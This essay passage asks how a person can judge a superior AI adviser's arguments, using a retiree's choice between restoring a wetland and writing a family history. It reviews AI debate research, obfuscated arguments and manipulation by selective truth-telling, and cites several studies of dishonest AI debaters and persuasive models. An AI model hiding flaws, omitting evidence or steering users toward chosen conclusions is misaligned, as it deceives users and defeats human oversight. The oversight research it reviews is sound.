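Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise, because anyone can eventually check some claims that only experts could assess when they were made. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether the astronomer was right. Repairing a car or curing an illness provides similar evidence. A correct answer is unlikely to be luck when there were thousands of possible answers.

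Goldman's conclusion is mixed. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic, expressing doubt that assessing rival experts will reliably lead novices to better-justified judgments.

### What being convinced is worth

Suppose the adviser's argument has 40 steps, all of which must hold, and Mara is 98% sure of each. If the steps are independent, the probability that they all hold is

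0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45.

She should therefore think it slightly more likely than not that the argument contains a mistake, even though every step seemed right to her. To be 90% sure of the whole argument, she would need to be about 99.7% sure of each step. Even if the argument failed, the wetland could still be the better choice for other reasons. But a person who checks one step at a time, without considering how her small doubts add up, can easily think an argument is much stronger than it is.

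Another calculation concerns the adviser's skill. Suppose Mara thinks it 50% likely that the wetland is better for her. The adviser would convince her with probability 0.95 if that were true and 0.90 if it were false. Once it has convinced her, the probability that the wetland is better should be

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51.

Being convinced after all those weeks of argument raises the probability that the adviser is right by about one percentage point, because she would probably have been convinced even if it were wrong. If the adviser had failed to convince her, the probability would have fallen to 33%, so its failure would have been much stronger evidence than its success. She needs to be better at resisting bad arguments. If the adviser would convince her only 30% of the time when it was wrong, being convinced would raise the probability from 50% to 76%.

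These figures are invented, but Costello and colleagues did find that an AI free to lie was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. The calculation also assumes that the adviser would argue for the wetland whether or not it was better. If Mara knew that the adviser recommended only what it believed and was usually right about such things, its recommendation alone would be good evidence. But then she would be deferring to the adviser, and the argument would add very little.

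In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander defends people who refuse to act on arguments they cannot refute. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, whose account of ancient history most historians reject, and found him obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed just as obviously correct, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped changing his mind only after reading other eccentric historians, who were equally convincing but contradicted one another. He concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and decided to believe the professors.

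Alexander's reasoning behind the second calculation is that if a false argument would sound as convincing as a true one, the fact that it convinces you is no evidence that it is true, and you should keep the view you had before. He applies this mainly to subjects that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments. He also admits a drawback, since only people who never learned to ignore arguments can discover that something everybody believes is wrong.

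Mara could follow this policy by telling the adviser that its argument is excellent and carrying on with the family history. That would be reasonable if she had thought hard about the project beforehand, and less so if it was just her first idea when she retired. She also can't fall back on expert opinion, because there are no experts on how she should spend her sixties. And if she always refused to act on arguments she could not refute, the adviser could never talk her out of a bad plan.

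### Two AIs and one judge

Alexander learned more from writers who contradicted each other than from any one of them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using such disagreement to supervise AI systems that reason better than people. Two AIs argue before a human judge, and training rewards the one that wins. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

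In an example from "AI Safety via Debate", two AIs, Alice and Bob, advise someone on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska. Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller, who judges the debate, does not have to compare every destination. If Alice had a better suggestion than Bali or a stronger objection to it, she would have given it, because that would help her win.

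The same idea could help Mara with the forty-step argument. To be sure it is sound, she would have to check every step, but an opponent needs to find only one false step. The opponent could say which half of the argument contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. After at most six rounds, only one step would be in dispute, and Mara might be able to check it.

Irving and colleagues prove that, in an idealised model where both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can carry out only short calculations can settle far harder problems, including who would win a game of Go with a limited number of moves. They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a simple image-recognition program. It identified 59.4% of handwritten digits from six random pixels. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won for 88.9% of the digits, even though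 the liar could use whichever false answer worked best.

*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on debate research, expresses the hope that the human judge will fully understand why an answer is correct and will not defer much to the AI. For Mara, this would be version A. But if she has judged a debate about step 23, she has checked only that step and accepts the other 39 because the opponent did not attack them. She is still relying on someone else, though this is better than relying on the adviser's silence, since the opponent had a reason to object.

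Debate also needs a judge who is not too easily swayed. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a judge who finds every new argument so persuasive that he always sides with whoever spoke last, much as Alexander did with Velikovsky and his critics. It also describes a dishonest debater who makes plausible claims that take a long time to refute, until the judge runs out of patience and goes with a first impression.

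### Mistakes that nobody can find

The halving procedure works only if the opponent knows where the mistake is. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with human debaters and judges and found that a dishonest debater could often make a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither side could locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

For example, quick tests can show that a very large number has factors without revealing what they are. Suppose both debaters have run such a test. The dishonest one picks a number X and says the large number has no factors below X and none above it, so it must be prime. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater cannot say which without finding a factor, and for some numbers no known method can find one in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

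Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust that trick. But they found similar arguments for all the physics problems they studied, and these looked much like honest ones. The honest debater could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong, and a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. Checking a few steps would not help much. If one of Mara's 40 steps is false and she checks four at random, she has a 10% chance of finding it.

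They also point out that experts are often justified in being 90% sure of something without being able to write down an argument a layperson could check. An ecologist might look at the soil and plants and rightly expect the marsh to recover because she has seen a hundred others. If Mara accepted only what someone could prove to her step by step, she would lose this kind of advice.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution. One AI, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, without finding the mistake. The prover must then pick a claim whose estimated probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller claims until a human can judge one directly. The prover gains or loses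 according to how far off the estimator was.

Suppose exactly one of the 40 steps is false and neither AI knows which. The estimator can give each step a 2.5% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true step, but it gains almost nothing by showing that the step is true, since the estimator already gave it a 97.5% chance of being true. A prover therefore gains little from hiding a mistake so well that even the prover cannot find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can find such probabilities without much more computing power than the prover.

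In exchange, the method rejects some correct arguments. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is *stable*, which means that small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. More exactly, if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. In the paper's example, an argument concludes that most studies of a drug find that it works, because two-thirds of them do. Here ρ is 4, so a 2% doubt about each study produces at most an 8% doubt about the conclusion. For a chain of 40 steps that must all hold, ρ is 40, and the same 2% doubt about each step could produce an 80% doubt about the conclusion if no two mistakes ever occurred together.

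Mara can use this idea without holding a debate. Suppose the adviser argues that the wetland suits her because she likes being outdoors, enjoys company, wants to be useful to the town and has time to spare. That argument could still hold if one of the reasons were wrong, whereas an argument that depends on every step of a long hydrological calculation would fail with a single error. She could ask the adviser for the first kind of argument wherever possible, and ask which single mistake would most weaken its case.

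### Experiments with human judges

Early experiments on debate had mixed results, according to the review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger AI models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text the judges could not see. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that without this advantage, debate did not consistently do better than letting judges answer the question directly.

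Two later experiments used human judges and compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for a true or a false answer. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. GPT-4o served as the debaters and the adviser. Carro and colleagues had 507 people judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft, and used Claude Opus 4.5. Both experiments had two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

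| Experiment | Method | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2 | 70.1 |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 |

The single adviser did not help people overall in either experiment, even though they could question it. Debate helped, but the judges in the later experiment were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Voting helped further, but group discussion of the debate did not. Mara might therefore do well to let several friends watch a debate about the marsh and record their votes before they talk to each other.

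Rahman and colleagues also provide real figures for the second calculation. When the single adviser contradicted what a judge believed, it persuaded the judge 74.7% of the time if it was right and 50.7% if it was wrong. Someone who started at 50% and was convinced by such an adviser should move to about 60%. This is better than 51%, but Mara's adviser would be far more persuasive than GPT-4o, and the gap between its two rates might be smaller.

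She could not safely leave the judging to a smaller AI. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised the accuracy of one AI judge, GPT-5.2, from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered the accuracy of a much smaller judge, Gemma-3-4B, from 72.3% to 47.5%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games. Debate did best for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the AI being supervised, but all four methods succeeded less often as that AI grew stronger.

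All these experiments needed a correct answer to compare the judges' answers with. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) studies debates on subjective questions and notes that a judge's accuracy cannot be computed for them. The evidence therefore suggests that debate could help Mara judge whether the marsh will recover, but it does not show that debate would help her judge whether the marsh should matter more to her than her grandmother's letters.

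### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematicians have a better way to handle arguments that are too long to follow. Irving and colleagues imagined a layperson judging a debate about a proof thousands of pages long. The debaters narrow their dispute to one inference, and the judge checks whether it is valid without knowing what most of its words mean. Irving and colleagues expected readers to find this unsettling, and asked whether a debater could sneak in a step that only looked logical.

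A proof assistant such as Lean removes most of this worry. Lean is a programming language in which people or AIs can write a proof so precisely that a small program can check every step. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean. You can be confident in such a proof even if you can't follow it and don't know how trustworthy its author is. The forty-step calculation no longer applies either, because the program checks the last step as reliably as the first.

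Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. A person who relies on Lean also learns only that the theorem is true, so she lacks the kind of understanding that Hills wants. That lack matters less for a mathematician, who can still use the theorem in her work, than for Mara, who has to live by her conclusion every day.

Mara could have a machine check the adviser's calculations about water levels, but not whether the wetland is the better way to spend ten years, because someone would first have to define "better" precisely. That would mean deciding how much her grandmother's letters matter compared with a restored marsh, which is most of what she is trying to work out.

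### Trying out a way of life

Experience is the closest thing Mara has to a proof checker. As with the eclipse, she can wait and see whether the adviser's predictions about her Saturdays come true. A trial period works as well in version C as in version B, because she can tell whether she is bored without following the argument.

A season on the marsh would reveal problems that appear early, such as a sore back, absent neighbours or water that drains away, but not whether the marsh will be full of thistles in ten years or whether her interest will outlast the novelty. Suppose she would enjoy the first season with probability 0.9 if the life suited her and 0.7 if it did not, since most people enjoy something new for a while. Then a good season should raise her confidence that the life suits her from 50% to only 56%, while a bad one should lower it to 25%, so she would learn more from a failed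 trial than from a successful one, as with the adviser's argument.

She also couldn't tell from a good season on the marsh how much she would have enjoyed the history. She could spend a few months on each, but it would be unfair to compare the marsh in May with the letters in February.

The adviser could easily spoil the trial by explaining away every bad morning. It might say that the first spring is always the hardest, which might even be true. Mara should write down beforehand what would count against the project and, before discussing the trial with the adviser, decide whether it has happened. Otherwise she would again be relying on the arguments of an adviser that could have convinced her either way.

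Reversible commitments help in a different way, by leaving Mara free to change her mind. If she leases the land for two years instead of buying it, she learns nothing extra about whether the wetland is right for her, but she can give it up if she finds that it isn't. This protects her against mistakes that neither she nor the adviser has thought of, including flaws in the argument that nobody could find.

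But reversibility can change what Mara is testing. Neighbours may not give up their weekends for someone who might leave next year, and Mara may be drawn to the project partly by the thought of seeing it through. A half-hearted attempt could fail even if a full commitment would have succeeded. And once her friends and her routine are all at the marsh, she may be unable to leave in practice, even though she is formally free to.

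Mara's later judgment is the most direct evidence about whether the life was worth choosing, but also the hardest to interpret. Checking a proof doesn't change Lean, but ten years on a marsh will change Mara. By the end she may be able to tell a reed warbler from a sedge warbler by ear, and she may hardly see her cousins.

Mara would probably have come to like writing the history too, so being glad she chose the wetland can show that she avoided a serious mistake, but not which choice was better. Regret would be stronger evidence, because most people come to like what they chose, and someone who still regrets a choice after ten years has not. For the same reason, she should look for people who gave up restoring wetlands as well as those who stayed, though the ones who gave up will be harder to find.

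Some changes of this kind don't make her a worse judge. If she learns to hear the difference between two birds, she has discovered something that was already there, and she could teach Inge to hear it too. But she might stop caring about her family's past without discovering anything. To check whether she has learned something, she could reread, every year or two, what she wrote before she began. If she still sees why the history mattered to her and can say what she has since learned that outweighs it, the change looks like learning. If she no longer sees why it mattered, she has lost the ability to weigh it against what she cares about now, and being happy at the marsh can't make up for that.

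## Does it matter who chooses which conclusion to argue for?

Every check Mara can run, from consulting a second adviser to spending a season on the marsh, tests a plan that the first adviser picked. Even if the plan passes them all and every argument for it was sound, that adviser may still have decided how she will spend ten years, because it chose which plan to argue for.

### Two good cases

There is a good case for the family history too. An adviser that had spent several weeks arguing for it could have told Mara that the county archive would take recordings of her aunts, and that she could keep working on the history even if her knees gave out.

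Two sound arguments cannot have contradictory conclusions, so if one proved that the wetland was the best choice for Mara, no other sound argument could prove that the history was. But most arguments about how to live prove only that there is a strong reason to choose something, and there can be strong reasons for several incompatible lives.

There may also be no fact about which life is better. The philosopher Ruth Chang says two options are *on a par* when neither is better but they are not exactly equal. To test for this, we can improve one option slightly. If the wetland and the history were exactly equal, adding a free pair of boots would make the wetland the better choice. If it seems silly to let the boots decide, the two are probably on a par. Chang thinks a person can then settle the matter by committing herself to one of them, but an adviser that argues for only one option may settle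 it for her.

We could measure how much the adviser's choice of case matters by comparing two probabilities:

selection effect = P(Mara chooses the wetland | the adviser argues for the wetland) − P(Mara chooses the wetland | the adviser argues for the history).

In version A the two probabilities might be 0.6 and 0.5, because Mara can make the opposing case herself. In version B they might be 0.9 and 0.2, and in version C close to 1 and 0. These numbers are invented, but researchers could estimate real ones by assigning the adviser's conclusion at random. Even in version A, she can make the opposing case only because she already had the history in mind. She could not make a case for a third project that nobody had mentioned.

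### Anna and Bob

The adviser's choice is easiest to criticise when it hides something. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, describes Anna and Bob, who are discussing the ethics of abortion. Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, knows some facts about fetal development that would make Bob wary of her position. She thinks these facts are true but would mislead him, so she deliberately avoids mentioning them. Breakey calls this *rational manipulation*, which occurs when:

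- A aims to persuade B of a thesis;
- A believes that the thesis is true and rationally justified;
- A knows of some accurate information that B might take as important evidence against the thesis;
- A deliberately leaves it out, for fear that it would mislead B;
- B has no compelling reason to expect A to leave it out.

Anna is arguing for something she believes, unlike Daphne, who used truths to convince Charles of a falsehood. Mara's adviser would be doing the same as Anna if it kept quiet about the marsh full of thistles up the coast because it was sure the different soil there made the comparison unfair and worried that Mara might draw the wrong conclusion.

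Breakey has three objections to this, all based on autonomy. The first is about consent. Bob agreed to a discussion, and he presumably wants to decide after considering everything he would find relevant. Anna is more convincing if she seems to be giving him the whole case, so she benefits from an impression she knows is false. Her method fails what Breakey calls a "sunlight test", because it would not work if Bob understood it.

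The second objection is that Anna does not respect Bob as a thinker. She has decided that he would reason badly about these facts, so she works around the weakness instead of telling him the facts and arguing about what they show. His belief is also fragile, because if he comes across the facts later, he may change his mind and stop trusting her. He will also still have whatever flaw in his reasoning made her hide them. Mara would be in this position when Inge mentioned the thistles. If the adviser had told her about them and explained the difference in soil, she could have answered Inge.

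The third objection is that people have a right to run their own lives. Breakey argues that even a demonstrably better reasoner has no right to govern another person's thoughts or actions, because each person's reason is for running their own life. When Anna manages Bob's beliefs, his later choices become less his own. She also takes away some of his freedom to choose what to learn, which Breakey considers an important part of running one's life.

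Breakey adds that people who plan to steer others tend to overrate their own judgment. A superior adviser might not have that fault, but the three objections would apply even to a persuader who never made mistakes.

The adviser might reply that Mara is like a child compared with it, and that good teachers often leave out misleading evidence. Breakey accepts this for children, who have a weaker claim to autonomy and will eventually be able to judge their teachers' choices for themselves. Stephen John thinks scientists may sometimes do something similar with adults, hiding the ordinary workings of climate science because laypeople have a false picture of how science operates and would wrongly lose confidence in its results. Breakey objects that this treats people's beliefs as instruments, and would allow it at most in rare and urgent cases where a great deal is at stake, which Mara's choice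 between two worthwhile projects is not.

The definition does not cover every way an adviser might use selection to persuade. Breakey does not count emphasis as manipulation, since a persuader with limited time may reasonably lead with her best points. That reason is weaker in long or repeated conversations like Mara's. Breakey also excludes evidence that the listener is known to have already. So the adviser would not be rationally manipulating Mara if it never mentioned her aunts' ages, even if she forgot about her aunts because every conversation was about the marsh. The adviser would also not meet the second condition if it had no view about which life was better and argued for the wetland only because somebody had told it to.

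McKenna gives an example that does not depend on what the persuader believes. A historian selects facts that make a favourite figure look good but sets them out in a plain, impartial style, which suggests that the selection was impartial too. McKenna calls this manipulative and perhaps deceptive, even though the historian may be engaging in rational persuasion.

### A different argument for each voter

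Mitchell (2024), in *A Too Intimate Internet*, finds a similar problem in political campaigns. A politician wants to win honestly, so he prepares sound arguments for each of his policies. He then gathers data on voters and shows each one only the arguments most likely to persuade them. He shows nothing to people who will never vote for him, because they would only start preparing objections. He does not lie or appeal to anyone's prejudices.

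Mitchell uses Paul Grice's theory of conversation to explain what is wrong with this. Grice observed that listeners expect a speaker to give as much information as the purpose of the conversation requires. Suppose a driver asks you how to get to the station. You truthfully say it is at the end of the next road but don't mention that the road is one-way and she can't drive down it. You have misled her, because she assumed you would have told her.

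Voters make the same assumption about the politician. A voter who firmly opposes one of his policies, and sees only his arguments for another, will assume that he does not care much about the first. He cannot say that he had to be brief, because an online campaign repeats its messages many times and could have used some of those repetitions for his other arguments. Each voter thinks she has seen what he stands for, but he has shown each group a different part of it.

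Mara will naturally assume that the adviser considered several ways to spend ten years and found the wetland best for her. If a conservation charity had paid for the adviser to recruit volunteers, that impression would be false, however sound the adviser's reasons were. Grice distinguished quietly violating a rule of conversation from openly opting out of it. The adviser could opt out by telling Mara that it would present only the case for the wetland.

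The evidence is mixed on how much a persuader gains by tailoring arguments to the listener. McKenna cites experiments by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive than human debaters when it had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation. But personal information made very little difference in the much larger British study of political persuasion. At present, an adviser may influence people more by choosing what to argue for than by choosing which of its reasons to give each listener.

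### The prosecutor's test

Selection can work even on a listener who reasons perfectly. Little (2023) reviews economists' models of persuasion in which the listener understands the speaker's strategy and updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The best-known example is from *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow.

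A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict. She starts out thinking that guilt is 30% likely, and she convicts if the probability reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses which test to run on the evidence and must report the result truthfully. With no test, the judge always acquits. With a perfect test, she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor does better with a test that always flags the guilty and also flags the innocent with probability 3/7:

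P(flag) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

P(guilty | flag) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although only 30% are guilty. She knows what the prosecutor wants and exactly how the test works, and nobody has lied to her.

The prosecutor cannot do better than this. Under Bayes' rule, the judge's beliefs must average 30% whatever the test, as they do here: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The prosecutor's best plan is therefore to raise the judge's belief in guilt exactly to the threshold in as many cases as possible and let it fall to zero in the rest.

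The judge gains nothing from the test. If she had acquitted everybody, she would have been right 70% of the time. With the test, she is right about all of the 40% she acquits and half of the 60% she convicts, which is again 70%.

This also applies to advice about how to live. Suppose volunteering at the wetland would suit 30% of people like Mara better than writing a family history, and each of them would choose it if she thought it at least 50% likely to suit her better. An adviser that wants volunteers suggests a weekend on the marsh in May, though a wet weekend in November might be more informative. Everyone suited to the wetland enjoys the weekend, and so do three-sevenths of the others. So 60% of the group volunteer, and half of these would have been better off writing their histories. They all drew the correct conclusion from the weekend, yet as a group they chose no better than if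 they had never asked for advice.

The analogy between the prosecutor and Mara's adviser fails in at least two ways. The defendant was guilty or innocent before the trial began, whereas what is better for Mara depends partly on what she comes to care about. The prosecutor also has to accept the judge's threshold for conviction, but Mara's adviser can change the standard by which she compares the two plans by arguing that being useful matters more than remembering her grandmother.

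Unlike Mara, the judge also knows the test's error rates and that the prosecutor will report any result. Mara's adviser can look at the evidence first and then mention only what helps its case. The economist Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that a rational listener can sometimes cope with this. If buyers know that a seller could prove how good a product is, they will take silence as a bad sign, which gives the seller a reason to speak. Mara could assume the worst if the adviser did not say how many restorations like hers had failed. But she can do this only for questions she has thought of, and the trouble in version B comes from questions she hasn't thought of.

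Finally, real people do not update their beliefs as the judge does. If listeners fully allowed for a speaker's one-sidedness, their beliefs would not, on average, move toward whatever the speaker argued for. In the conspiracy experiments people's beliefs did move that way, apparently because they allowed too little for one-sidedness, so a real adviser might be even more persuasive than the prosecutor.

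### When a few advisers serve everyone

The prosecutor influences only one judge at a time, but a popular AI adviser might favor the same side in conversations with millions of people. In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna considers four arguments for worrying about AI that persuades people with genuine reasons.

McKenna is not convinced by the objection that it is irrational to let an AI persuade you. Someone who hears good arguments for lower taxes from a chatbot, thinks about them and changes her mind is responding to evidence. She might do better to ask an extremely well-informed friend, but few people have such a friend for every subject.

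Another argument, which draws on Mill, is that if everyone gets their summaries and arguments from AI, eventually nobody may understand the grounds for what people believe. McKenna is undecided about this, because it is hard to say why people would stop constructing and examining arguments for themselves.

McKenna takes the sophistry argument more seriously. The sophists of ancient Greece taught rhetoric for money, and "sophist" came to mean anyone who will argue cleverly for any conclusion. Similarly, a chatbot will argue that eating meat is wrong and then, on request, that it isn't. Most disputed questions have good arguments on several sides, and no one person can think of them all, so people depend on each other for a fair sample. McKenna calls this supply the marketplace of arguments, and worries most that a few powerful actors could come to dominate it. A person takes a long time to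 develop an argument and get others to read it, while an AI can produce a huge number of them in minutes, and only a few companies have the resources to build the leading systems. Even if these companies meant well and used only good arguments, they could determine which side of a question people heard most about.

The last argument is political. Any rules for the proper use of persuasive AI will have to mention things that people disagree about, such as whether a conclusion is true. If a health authority uses AI to promote a new vaccine, people who trust the vaccine will probably approve and people who don't will be suspicious.

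McKenna wrote when AI seemed to be about as persuasive as people, and argued that its quantity was the main concern. AI has since out-persuaded champion debaters, which makes the worry more serious. But this market may be easier to enter than McKenna assumed, because people can train small open models to be persuasive and run them on a laptop. Even so, most people looking for advice will use one of a few popular apps, so the companies behind those apps could have far more influence than anyone else.

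Suppose two million newly retired people ask the same adviser how to spend their time, and the adviser's slight preference for outdoor projects changes the minds of 5% of them. Then 100,000 people will live differently because of it. Each of them may have good reasons and be happy with the choice, and none of them could detect the preference from their own conversation. If far fewer people wrote family histories as a result, later retirees would meet fewer people who could tell them what writing one was like.

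Perhaps nobody intended the adviser to have this preference. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that the usual accounts of manipulation do not fit such cases, because those accounts require a manipulative intention or attitude, which is often absent when an algorithm selects what people see. Graff appeals instead to autonomy, which requires in part that a person's reasons for acting cohere with her own commitments and life plans.

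### Everyone who gives advice selects

Human advisers also choose which options to suggest. A keen gardener will suggest a garden, and a careers teacher will mention the five professions that seem most suitable rather than all five hundred. People also need someone to narrow their options. Koralus describes a dilemma in which a person facing complex decisions without help may be overwhelmed and lose her agency, but may lose some autonomy if someone else controls how her choices are framed. Mara would not have been better off with an equally long argument for every possible way to spend ten years.

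The adviser could choose what to argue for according to the advisee's own values. If she says she wants to be outdoors, useful and in company, and the adviser uses these criteria to narrow hundreds of projects to three, she has set the standard and the adviser has only applied it. A good librarian does the same for a reader. On Graff's account, this seems mostly harmless, because the reasons she hears will fit her commitments.

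This defends an adviser that chooses the reasons most relevant to what she values, but not one that chooses the reasons most likely to persuade her. These are often the same reasons, but they differ when something affects her more than she thinks it should. If a photograph of a heron would sway her more than the drainage survey, but she would say the survey matters more, an adviser selecting by relevance would show her the survey first.

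Mara's values may also support more than one plan. She cares about both her family and her town, so the adviser could start from either and truthfully say that it was following her values. The conversations could also change those values. If the adviser convinces her in the first week that being useful matters most, and in the second recommends the most useful project, it is relying on a value that it helped to produce. She could guard against this by writing down what she cares about before the first conversation and asking which of those things each suggestion would serve.

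A superior adviser differs from human advisers in two other ways. A friend can usually argue well only for the things he knows and loves, so Mara can guess his bias and allow for it. A superior adviser could argue well for almost anything, so she learns much less about its bias from what it says. Human advisers also have different biases, so Inge's enthusiasm and her cousins' might balance the keen gardener's. But if Inge and the cousins consult the same adviser as Mara, their suggestions may start to match its own.

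### Where companies and regulators draw the line

OpenAI and Anthropic both have rules about selection for their own models. In the December 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, including by emphasizing things selectively or omitting viewpoints. It also treats deliberately withholding facts that would materially change a user's understanding as a kind of lying. In the January 2026 version of the constitution for its model Claude, Anthropic counts creating a false impression through true statements or selective framing as deception. It adds a test much like Breakey's: if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

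An adviser that hid the thistles from Mara would have behaved badly under either set of rules. Both companies let their models argue for one side when a user asks, so Mara could still request the best case for the wetland. OpenAI also has a rule that applies to Mitchell's politician. Its models may write general political arguments but should not help anyone exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group to change their political views.

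Researchers at Google DeepMind used a different distinction in a 2026 study of harmful manipulation with about 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. They contrasted persuasion by facts and evidence with manipulation that exploits people's emotional and cognitive weaknesses to trick them into harmful choices. An adviser that used only sound arguments would seem to be persuading rather than manipulating, whichever conclusion it had picked.

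European law covers even less of what Mara's adviser might do. El-Sayed and Brown quote the European Parliament's 2023 wording for the AI Act's ban on manipulation, most of which the final Act keeps. The ban applies only to systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must also appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made, and cause or be likely to cause significant harm. An adviser that hid the thistles might meet every condition except the last, since Mara would hardly suffer significant harm by restoring a marsh instead of writing a book. The Act therefore gives people little protection against an adviser that steers them from one good life to another, and a law that protected them would be difficult to write.

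The texts also differ on people who cannot evaluate the arguments. In its February 2025 guidelines on the Act's prohibited practices, the European Commission describes legitimate persuasion as open about its aims, accurate, and supportive of the person's ability to evaluate the information. Read strictly, this would require the adviser in version C to teach Mara some hydrology before trying to persuade her. The Act also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, but it does not list being far less intelligent than the adviser.

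Anthropic's position is closer to Hardwig's. In its constitution, it accepts that people reasonably rely on doctors and encyclopedias that they cannot check, as long as the source is reliable and their trust responds to how reliable it is. It may be hard for people to adjust their trust in this way. The International AI Safety Report 2026, by a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept an AI's output without enough scrutiny. And in the experiments on moral advice, people followed the AI equally often whatever its record.

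### What Mara could ask for

Mara could ask the adviser to argue for the family history as skillfully as it argued for the wetland. If she then felt equally drawn to both, she would know she had been convinced earlier largely because she had heard only one case. This test would work less well for questions of fact, because if the marsh will almost certainly recover, an equally convincing argument that it won't would only mislead her.

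She also could not easily tell whether the adviser had tried as hard the second time. It might write just as much about the history but leave out the one point that would have changed her mind. She could ask a different system to make the case for the history, without telling it what the first had recommended, and toss a coin to decide which case to read first. She would still have heard nothing about any third plan.

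The adviser could also disclose its aim. Breakey's fifth condition would then no longer hold, because Mara would know to expect a one-sided case. Jurors are in a similar position when a court tells them that it will withhold certain kinds of evidence. Disclosure would make the adviser's conduct fairer, but it might not change what Mara decides. The judge knows what the prosecutor is trying to do and still convicts 60% of defendants. The judge would be better off if she could order a different test.

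A useful disclosure would therefore help Mara ask for something different. The adviser could tell her which other plans it had considered, why it had dropped them, and the strongest fact against its recommendation. If it had a bias that nobody intended, it would have no aim to disclose, but the company could publish how often the adviser recommends each kind of project to people in her position.

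Rival advisers could give her the equivalent of a different test. Suppose the defence in the court example can order further tests on the defendants the prosecutor's test flags. The judge thinks each of them is exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the slightest new doubt will lead her to acquit. The prosecutor now needs a more informative test to get any convictions. In *Competition in Persuasion* (2017), Gentzkow and Kamenica show that, under certain conditions, adding rival persuaders never leaves the listener with less information.

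Rivals help most when they want different conclusions. Two AI advisers might both prefer outdoor projects, so Mara's aunts would be better rivals. The aunts want someone to write the history, and they know things about the family that aren't in the letters. They might misjudge what would suit Mara, but they are unlikely to make the same mistakes as the adviser.
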